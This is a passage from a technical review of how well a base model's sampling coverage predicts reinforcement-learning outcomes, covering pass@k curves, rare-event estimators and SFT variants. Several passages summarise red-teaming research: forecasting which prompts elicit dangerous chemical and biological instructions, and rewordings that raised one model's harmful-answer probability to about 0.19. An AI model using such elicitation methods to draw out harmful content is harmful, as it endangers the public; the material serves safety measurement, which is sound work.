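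The basic tournament requires only log-probabilities on held-out text, without sampling or an answer checker. But it only ranks checkpoints and doesn't give an absolute forecast. If every checkpoint assigns too little probability to the same solutions, comparing them won't reveal the problem, and the winner may still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Whether cleverer exploration removes the need for coverage

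Best-of-N draws blindly from the base model. A learning algorithm could search more deliberately, for example by trying responses unlike those it has already scored, so the need for coverage might be a weakness of crude methods. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine this using a stricter measure, the coverage coefficient:

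C = max π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

The maximum is taken over all prompts and responses, π₀ is the starting model, and π* is the optimum of KL-regularised training. If training must raise the success rate on a prompt from 0.0001 to 0.9, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 9,000, so C is 9,000 for that prompt.

The framework counts the responses an algorithm scores separately from those it samples. Deliberate exploration can make the number scored independent of C, but not the number sampled. In the worst case, any algorithm in the framework must either score a sizeable fraction of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with C, up to a cap set by the KL penalty and the size of the model class. The proof uses a case with one good response that the base model rarely produces. To find it, an algorithm can either search blindly through the possible parameter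 settings, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters, or sample from the base model until the response appears.

The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the base model and sends a pair for scoring only if it differs enough from earlier ones. The number of samples still grows with the coverage coefficient C, but the number of scores barely does. This would help most where scoring is expensive, as when experts must read each answer. It would help little for mathematics with an automatic checker, because generating the samples usually takes more compute than scoring them.

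The result depends on strong assumptions. The trainable model is simple, comparable to a network in which only the last layer is trained, and it must be able to represent the optimum. The algorithm learns about a response only by sampling it, and the hard case has a single prompt. These assumptions rule out the two main ways around low tail mass in practice, which are imitating demonstrations and learning from easier prompts. Foster and colleagues show that clever exploration is not a general way around it either.

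### Improving coverage before reinforcement learning

If coverage matters for reinforcement learning, improving it beforehand should lead to better results. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the SFT stage. Standard SFT keeps raising the probability of every example, including those the model already produces readily. TailSFT records each example's loss under the initial model. At each training step, it leaves out the examples in the batch whose losses have fallen most since then and trains on the rest.

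They applied both methods to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model, using one mathematics dataset and three coding datasets. TailSFT gave a higher pass@16 in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and test. The largest gain, from 24.2% to 41.0%, was on a test of predicting a program's output. In the other three combinations, pass@16 fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points. Changes in pass@1 were mixed.

They then ran the same GRPO procedure from both kinds of checkpoint, with four answers per prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage score for standard SFT, then for TailSFT. MBPP+ is a set of short Python problems, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

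| SFT data, test | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 24.8 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME | 3.7 / 4.0 | 15.2 / 18.3 | 14.4 / 15.6 |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0 / 51.4 | 74.7 / 78.8 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 76.3 |

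In all three coding comparisons, the checkpoint with the higher pass@1 before GRPO ended up worse afterwards. Ranking the six coding checkpoints by pass@16 before GRPO gives the same order as ranking them by pass@1 afterwards, although some of the gaps are tiny. The checkpoint with the lowest pass@1 beforehand finished third.

This is better evidence than a correlation between unrelated models, because within each row only the SFT method differs. But it comes from only one base model and five comparisons. TailSFT may also change more than coverage. For instance, it may keep the model closer to its starting point, which could itself improve later training.

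Malladi and colleagues also offer a way to predict where TailSFT will help. They take problems that the base model solves sometimes but not always within 16 samples, and compare the estimated pass@16 that a standard SFT run loses on some of them with what it gains on others. In 11 of the 18 combinations, the losses were larger. TailSFT improved coverage on those problems in ten of the 11 and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also improved coverage in some combinations where the gains were larger, so a low ratio of losses to gains doesn't rule out a benefit.

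### Longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune

Coverage is measured from a model's outputs, so it can miss differences between checkpoints that appear only when training changes the weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The base model kept improving through the end of pretraining at 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. On some measures it was no better than a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They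 did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

They suggest this happens because longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. The gains from longer pretraining outweighed the added damage only up to a point. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, produced the same pattern. A lower rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model also learned the new task less well.

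The checkpoints in the OLMo-1B comparison all came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this fall itself makes the model more sensitive, because it leaves the model at a sharper point, where a small movement of the weights raises the loss more. However, in the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in final learning rates can't explain that rise.

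*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) adds independent evidence that longer language-model pretraining doesn't reliably make fine-tuning more stable, and sometimes makes it less stable. How developers fine-tune matters too. Rofin and colleagues trained four 1-billion-parameter models to the same fine-tuning loss at different learning rates, and the higher rates harmed general abilities more. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to OLMo-1B and found that switching gradually from pretraining to instruction data, or mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning, reduced the damage from overtraining.

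This sensitivity may not show in a checkpoint's samples or log-probabilities. Someone with access to the weights could look for it by adding a little noise to them and measuring how much the loss rises, which would take far less compute than a trial fine-tuning run.

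## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Suppose a researcher samples a base model 1,024 times on a hard problem and finds no correct answer. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate after n failures is 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,024 samples. In the training run of 1.64 million samples described earlier, a success rate of 0.3% on every prompt would yield about 4,800 rewarded samples, which is plenty for GRPO to reinforce. At least one Gemma checkpoint, discussed later, improved in training even though no successes had been observed beforehand.

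Pooling problems gives a tighter limit, but only on their average success rate. If the model fails all 1,024 attempts at each of 500 problems, that limit is about 6 in a million, which corresponds to ten rewarded samples in the same run. One of the 500 problems could still have a success rate of 0.3% if the rest were at zero. To show that the expected number of successes in the run is below one, the researcher would need about 4.9 million failures with no successes, three times as many samples as the run uses.

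Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event is much rarer than one in n, its observed frequency in n samples is almost always zero, whether its true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Estimating such a probability requires either an assumption about the shape of the tail or some evidence besides counts of successes and failures.

### Extrapolating across problems

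A benchmark contains problems of many difficulties, and the ones a model does solve carry some information about the ones it doesn't. Let f(p) be the density of single-sample success rates across problems. The expected share still unsolved after k samples is

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp

For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), which is nearly zero unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the density near zero matters, then. Suppose that it behaves like C·p^(b−1) there. Substituting u = kp gives

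1 − pass@k ≈ C ∫₀^∞ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = C k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The last integral, Γ(b), doesn't depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as a power of k. Taking ten times as many samples cuts the unsolved share tenfold when b = 1, but only halves it when b = 0.3, because many problems then have success rates very close to zero.

This derivation comes from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which also proves the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires a density of this form. On any single problem, the chance of failing all k attempts falls exponentially with k. The paper shows that the hardest few items explain why averages in earlier data, over 128 competition mathematics problems and over 159 harmful requests put to commercial models, followed power laws instead.

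The power law fails when the density has no such tail. Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with all the harmful requests within the sampling budget, and its curve fell faster than any power law. The same integral also implies the opposite failure. If the model can never solve 10% of the problems, the curve levels off at 0.1, and an extrapolation from only the early part would eventually fall below that floor. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a fitted b as an effective slope over the measured range of k, which matches the exponent of the tail only in the limit.

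Schaeffer and colleagues also found a better way to estimate b than fitting a line to the pass@k curve. With 100 samples per problem, they couldn't distinguish a success rate of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, but they could count the problems with no successes. They chose a family of distributions for the success rates and fit it so that the probability below the measurable range matched the share of problems with no successes. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy.

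Such a fit predicts how many problems are in the tail, but not which ones. If 30% of problems are unsolved after 100 samples and b is 0.5, about 3% should remain unsolved after 10,000. A developer could use this estimate to decide whether a set of training problems is worth keeping, although at large k some of the newly solved problems will have been solved by lucky guesses.

### Extrapolating across prompts

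A developer may also want to know about the opposite extreme, where one unusual prompt among many draws out a behaviour that the others almost never do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour. They measure this probability on a few hundred prompts and forecast its highest value among tens of thousands from the same source.

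Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. In extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, the upper tails of many distributions take one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line in ψ. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones. Along this line, −log p for the top 1-in-n prompt falls as a power of n.

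Suppose the best of 100 prompts has an elicitation log-probability of −20 and the best of 1,000 has −14. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the log-probability by 0.7. At that rate, the best of 100,000 should have about −6.9. The elicitation probability would rise from 2 in a billion to 1 in 1,000.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its tail. The table gives average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the estimate is off by a factor of about 50.

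| Forecast quantity | Meaning | Gumbel fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one occurrence when each of n prompts gets one response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query tests covered two Claude models and their base models. The Gumbel fit's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Fewer underestimates matter if the forecast is meant to warn of danger.

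These forecasts are useful, but a line fitted to ten points is unreliable, and Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same distribution, while real users change their prompts once they see what works. For reinforcement learning, behaviour frequency looks like the most relevant of the three quantities. Applied to correct answers, which Jones and colleagues did not try, it would estimate how many training prompts have a success rate high enough for most GRPO groups to contain a success.

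### Reading probabilities instead of counting

For most of those elicitation probabilities, Jones and colleagues wrote one harmful answer for each substance and computed the probability the model gave it, which takes a single pass through the network. This gives a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, often a very weak one, because it misses every other wording. They also scored only the key word, given the words before it. That gives higher figures but assumes that someone has already written the start of the answer for the model. In a smaller test, they sampled up to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word. Many of the tails, though not all, still followed a roughly straight line.

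Sampling and reading can also work together. Suppose the question is how often a particular token v appears anywhere in a response. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, draw ordinary responses and add up, at each position until v first appears, the probability the model gave to v as the next token:

Σ p(v | tokens so far)

Averaged over responses, this sum equals the true probability, and every response contributes to it even if v never appears. For the rarest events tested, with probabilities around one in a billion, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate.

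The same idea applies to problems with a short final answer. A researcher could let the model write its reasoning, stop it just before the answer, and record the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The average over many samples estimates the success rate, provided the model reliably reaches a recognisable point where the answer comes next. This helps when the model reasons well but splits its probability among several answers, and much less when the right answer depends on an idea that appears in one reasoning chain in a million, because the samples will still miss it.

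### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deals with that case by drawing from a second model, the proposal q, which produces the rare behaviour more often. Each response counts in proportion to how likely the original model p was to write it:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ p(y)/q(y) ] · 1[y shows the behaviour]

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal q can produce every successful response that the model p can, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose p reaches the correct answer by method A with probability 6 in 10 million and by method B with probability 4 in 10 million, for a total of 1 in a million. If q uses A half the time and B once in 100,000 samples, only about 1% of batches of 1,000 samples will contain B. The other 99% will give estimates near 6 in 10 million, which look reliable because they are so similar. When B does appear, its large weight raises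 the estimate to about 40 times the true value.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often five safety-tuned models would answer harmful requests. They built proposals by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal signals as it generates text, and took the vector from the difference between safe and unsafe examples. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The brute-force figures rest on 10,000 samples per request, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the method is for probabilities below 1 in 10,000.

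Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of even rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce the event, with a KL penalty to keep it from doing so in only a few of the possible ways. They tested more than 300 events, most of them the appearance of a chosen token, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model of 2.6 billion parameters. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used to train the copy. The method needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to producing the event. For a chosen token, the token's probability can serve as that signal. A correct proof has no such obvious signal, and one that favours a particular kind of proof would lead the method to undercount the others.

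A third approach needs no second model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample from a tilted distribution. This has the same form as the optimum of KL-regularised training with some score as the reward, so in principle the method samples from the ideal trained model without training it. The sampler cuts a text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the result according to the score. Dorman and colleagues used it to study unusually hard-to-read stories from a model with 8 million parameters. Gradual changes in a readability score can guide the sampler's search, but a reward of 0 or 1 provides no such guidance. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events and found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

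For a base model's correct solutions, the proposal could be a post-trained relative, or the base model itself with a hint added to the prompt. Long solutions are difficult because the weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 3.2. At that spread, roughly 22,000 successful samples are as informative as one equally weighted sample.

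### Estimates from activations

All of these methods have to produce an example of the event, or something close to one. Wu and Hilton asked whether they could instead estimate the probability from the network's internal activations, without needing an example. They fed random token sequences to transformers of one, two and four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

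The paper's main activation method records the network's last internal vector for each input and splits it into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so 65,536 inputs produce about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would make the target token the top choice. Importance sampling over inputs did better in the paper's tests, and both methods beat plain sampling.

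That ranking depended partly on the scoring. Many importance-sampling estimates were exactly zero, which the error measure could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a forecaster wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros. They found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens and that the pairing method tended to overestimate. Their own method starts from a population of artificial activation vectors, discards those furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats. Thirty rounds that each keep half would reach a probability of about one in a billion. This method generally had the smallest errors when over-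 and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the pairing method did best because of its upward bias.

These experiments do not yet estimate what a post-training forecast needs, which is how often a model reaches a correct solution when its tokens are sampled at random. In the experiments, only the input is random. The model always picks its top token, and the event being estimated is a single token, whereas a solution is a long text.

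### What disturbs the measurements

A base model may fail because it does not treat the prompt as a question. If it attempts an answer in 2% of samples and is right in a quarter of those attempts, its measured success rate is 0.5%, and training that only taught it to attempt an answer every time would raise the rate to 25%. If the same 2% applied to every problem, the pass@k curve would keep its exponent, but reaching any given score would take about 50 times as many samples as it would if the model always attempted an answer. Two quick ways to check for this are reading a few dozen failures and counting attempts separately from correct answers.

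A prompt's wording can affect the success rate even when the model attempts an answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 0.19 under the most effective rewording. A success rate measured with one prompt therefore may not hold for other wordings of the same request. The effect could be smaller for mathematics problems, because safety training may make models unusually sensitive to the phrasing of harmful requests.

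In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) used this sensitivity. They added general advice to mathematics prompts during reinforcement learning, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry, and trained the model to reproduce the resulting correct answers without the advice. This improved a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more than ordinary training did. It gave no improvement with a 4-billion-parameter model, for which the advice had also not raised pass@256 before training. They suggest comparing pass@k with and without the advice, which takes little compute, to test whether the method is worth trying. Both models had already been post-trained, so a base model might respond differently.

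Changing the sampling temperature can change a tail probability by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a solution requires a token with probability 0.01 when the only alternative has probability 0.99. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the required token's probability to about 0.0005. If the solution requires three such tokens, its probability falls from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10 billion. A top-95% cut-off would reduce it to zero. The sampling settings should therefore match those of the planned training run. Dilkes and colleagues, for instance, trained at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

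Response-length limits cause long correct solutions to be counted as failures. If nine correct solutions in ten run past 4,096 tokens, a test with that limit measures only a tenth of the true success rate, and the forecast will be too low for a run that allows 8,192. Memorised test items cause the opposite error. If the pretraining corpus contained the answers to a random 10% of the problems, the unsolved share would be 10% too low at every k. The fitted exponent would not change, so the error could not be detected from the curve. Using questions written after the corpus was collected avoids this.

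### From the fixed model to the trained one

Every method in this section forecasts the behaviour of a fixed model. Applying the forecast to the model after training requires a further assumption about which probabilities training will raise, and by how much. Even if a method correctly forecasts that 10,000 samples from the base model would solve 97% of the problems, training may still not make those problems easy.

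Decugis and colleagues show how much the effect of post-training depends on the training recipe. GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives very little weight, on average, to problems with success rates near zero. A variant called MaxRL divides each problem's weight by its success rate, so a problem with a rate of 0.0001 counts 10,000 times as much as it would without that division, provided the run samples a success on it. On a set of software-repair tasks, the first method gained mainly by making the model reliable on problems it already solved about half the time, while MaxRL shifted more of the training toward hard problems. The base model's fitted exponent would have been the same for both runs, so it could not have predicted this difference.

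## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what the base model samples

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should solve every problem the trained model solves, given enough samples. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k at large k before and after training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison that most later work responds to.

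### Base models catch up at large k

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR without SFT first. They used six tests, ranging from GSM8K to AIME, and drew 128 samples per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the two smallest. They gave the base models no worked examples. For programming and for mathematics questions with pictures, they started from models that already had some post-training, because RLVR straight from a base model is less stable on those tasks.

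At k = 1, the trained models scored higher than the base models, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

The pass@k curves of the base model and the trained model can cross because a benchmark score is an average over problems. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, and training raises the rate to 50% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 0.02 to 0.40, while pass@256 falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

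Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems. The table gives percentages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

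The loss on test problems is about seven of the 821 after 150 steps and about 43 after 450. In a comparison of six algorithms, GRPO had the same pass@256 of 68.3, while three of the others scored slightly above the base model's 69.1. The evidence for lost coverage in this experiment therefore comes mainly from the later steps. All six algorithms left pass@1 on the test problems more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so a forecaster who expected training to raise pass@1 to that level would have been far too optimistic.

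### Whether the solutions were already there

The models solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

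Yue and colleagues went further and argued that all the trained model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model. Their evidence came from perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for text to which a model assigns higher probability. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers per problem from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on every answer. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers.

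Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor guide to how often a model would produce a given kind of answer. In a long answer, even a huge change in total probability is spread over so many tokens that each token's probability barely changes. A kind of answer that the base model writes once in 10,000 samples can therefore have almost the same perplexity as one it writes routinely.

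Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k tested. This fits the earlier argument that SFT can teach solutions the base model would never have sampled.

### Getting much of the gain without training

If training mostly makes likely answers likelier, a different way of sampling might have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from what they call the power distribution. It raises the base model's probability for each whole text to a power α and rescales the results to add up to one. They set α to 4. This is the optimum of KL-regularised training when the reward is the base model's own log-probability and β is 1/3, because

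π₀ · exp(3 log π₀) = π₀⁴

Nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is correct.

Sampling at a low temperature is similar to power sampling but works one token at a time. Suppose first token A leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and first token B leads to two texts with probability 0.3 each. Power sampling with α = 4 picks A 61% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is larger than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. Sampling at temperature 1/4 picks A only 16% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is smaller than 0.6⁴. Power sampling thus favours a token that leads to one very likely text over one that leads to several less likely texts.

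Computing the power distribution exactly would require summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the kind of cut-and-rewrite sampling that Dorman and colleagues used, taking the text's own likelihood as the score. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives single-answer accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. The GRPO version was trained on MATH problems. HumanEval is a programming test, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

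| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

Lowering the temperature alone gave two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500. A forecaster should therefore measure the base model at a low temperature as well as at temperature 1, or a change of sampler settings may look like a gain from training. Power sampling also had a higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH-500 for every k above 1, so raising pass@1 doesn't have to reduce coverage.

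Still, the method can only help where the base model's likely answers tend to be right. If the most likely answer to a problem is wrong, the method would make that answer more common, whereas a reward for correctness would make it less common.

### Models with a known pretraining corpus

Qwen's developers have not disclosed all their pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell where a trained model's behaviour came from. To avoid this problem, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of data. The mixtures included up to three sets of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in words. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions with reinforcement learning, mostly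 using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and tracked which format the models used.

A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the questions. Most of its improvement in pass@1 came at the same time, and its pass@64 fell slightly by the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still gave some answers in words and pass@64 stayed stable, while final pass@1 was about the same. By contrast, a KL penalty in an experiment by Yue and colleagues left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

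The base model's samples didn't reliably show which answer format would dominate after reinforcement learning. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and training moved it to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but training moved the model to OpenMathInstruct1 and its accuracy fell. A 1-billion-parameter model moved to answers in words, which had been its least common format. In most runs, the format with the highest initial accuracy became dominant, so a forecaster could start from that rule but should expect exceptions.

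The models still improved on other tests after settling on one format. After training on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model with all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500. On recent AIME problems, pass@1 barely changed for any of the 1-billion-parameter models, but pass@64 improved.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also used a purpose-built model, with 1 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of pretraining. GRPO on a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 rose too. When the researchers ran SFT first, SFT raised pass@32 substantially and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. They attribute this loss of coverage to the earlier SFT, because it has already shown the model solutions to the same questions and so leaves little for the model to discover during reinforcement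 learning.

That can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues also found losses in models that had gone straight from pretraining to RLVR. The results also stop at k = 32, and many of Yue and colleagues' curves cross at larger k. Some random seeds failed to improve the earliest checkpoints at all, and the reported scores come only from the runs that worked. So a checkpoint that solves 2% of problems may be a good candidate for training and still fail to improve in a given run.

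### Counting only sound reasoning

When k is large, a model can solve a problem by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the base model's solutions. Of the six hardest AIME problems that the base model solved and that they could judge clearly, five had at least one sample with valid reasoning.

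In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked far more samples. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if the final answer and the reasoning are both correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each piece of reasoning several times, and the researchers read some of the doubtful cases themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems.

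The base model caught up as before with ordinary pass@k, but with the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training cutoff, so the base model could not have memorised its answers. On MATH-500 and a smaller competition set, the base model still caught up, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

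This is good evidence that lucky guesses explain much of the base model's apparent coverage on AIME, but it depends on the judge. The trained model gets the right answer more often, so the judge has more chances to accept faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues also scored the samples under a stricter rule that required every judgement to be favourable, which should reduce such errors.

Guessing is a much smaller problem in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher pass@k than the model it was trained from, for k up to 1,024. This shows that RLVR can widen coverage, but the starting model was distilled, so RLVR may or may not do the same for a plain base model.

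### Coverage can rise on one test and fall on another

Training length may matter too. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier runs had stayed within one domain and stopped before the models could fully explore. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training and acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

Cheng and colleagues help reconcile these results by testing the same trained models on six benchmarks, with 1,024 samples per problem. The table shows pass@1024, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. CodeContests is a programming test, and BoxNet requires a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets.

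| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base, before | After | Gemma-3-12B-IT, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 63.1 | 63.7 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 34.0 | 51.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons and rose for both models on BoxNet. Starting scores explain part of this pattern, because a model that already solves 98% of a test within 1,024 samples can gain at most two percentage points but can lose many more.

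Some of these changes mean very little. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get 99% of them right within 16 attempts. Qwen's drop from 100% means only that the trained model never picked the right option for five questions. Qwen's AIME changes each depend on two problems. On AIME 2024, the trained model failed two problems that the base model had solved, one in three of 1,024 samples and the other in one. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two problems that the base model had not, one in 24 samples and the other in one. A fresh set of samples could easily change three of these four outcomes, and neither AIME change is statistically significant.

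Other changes are too large to be sampling noise. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of all pairwise differences in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Qwen's base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 samples. After training on mathematics and code together, the model failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow. Gemma failed one BoxNet problem in all 1,024 samples before training and solved it in 749 afterwards, although this training included only mathematics. Even if Gemma's earlier success rate was 0.3%, the upper limit implied by 1,024 failures, training raised it about 240-fold.

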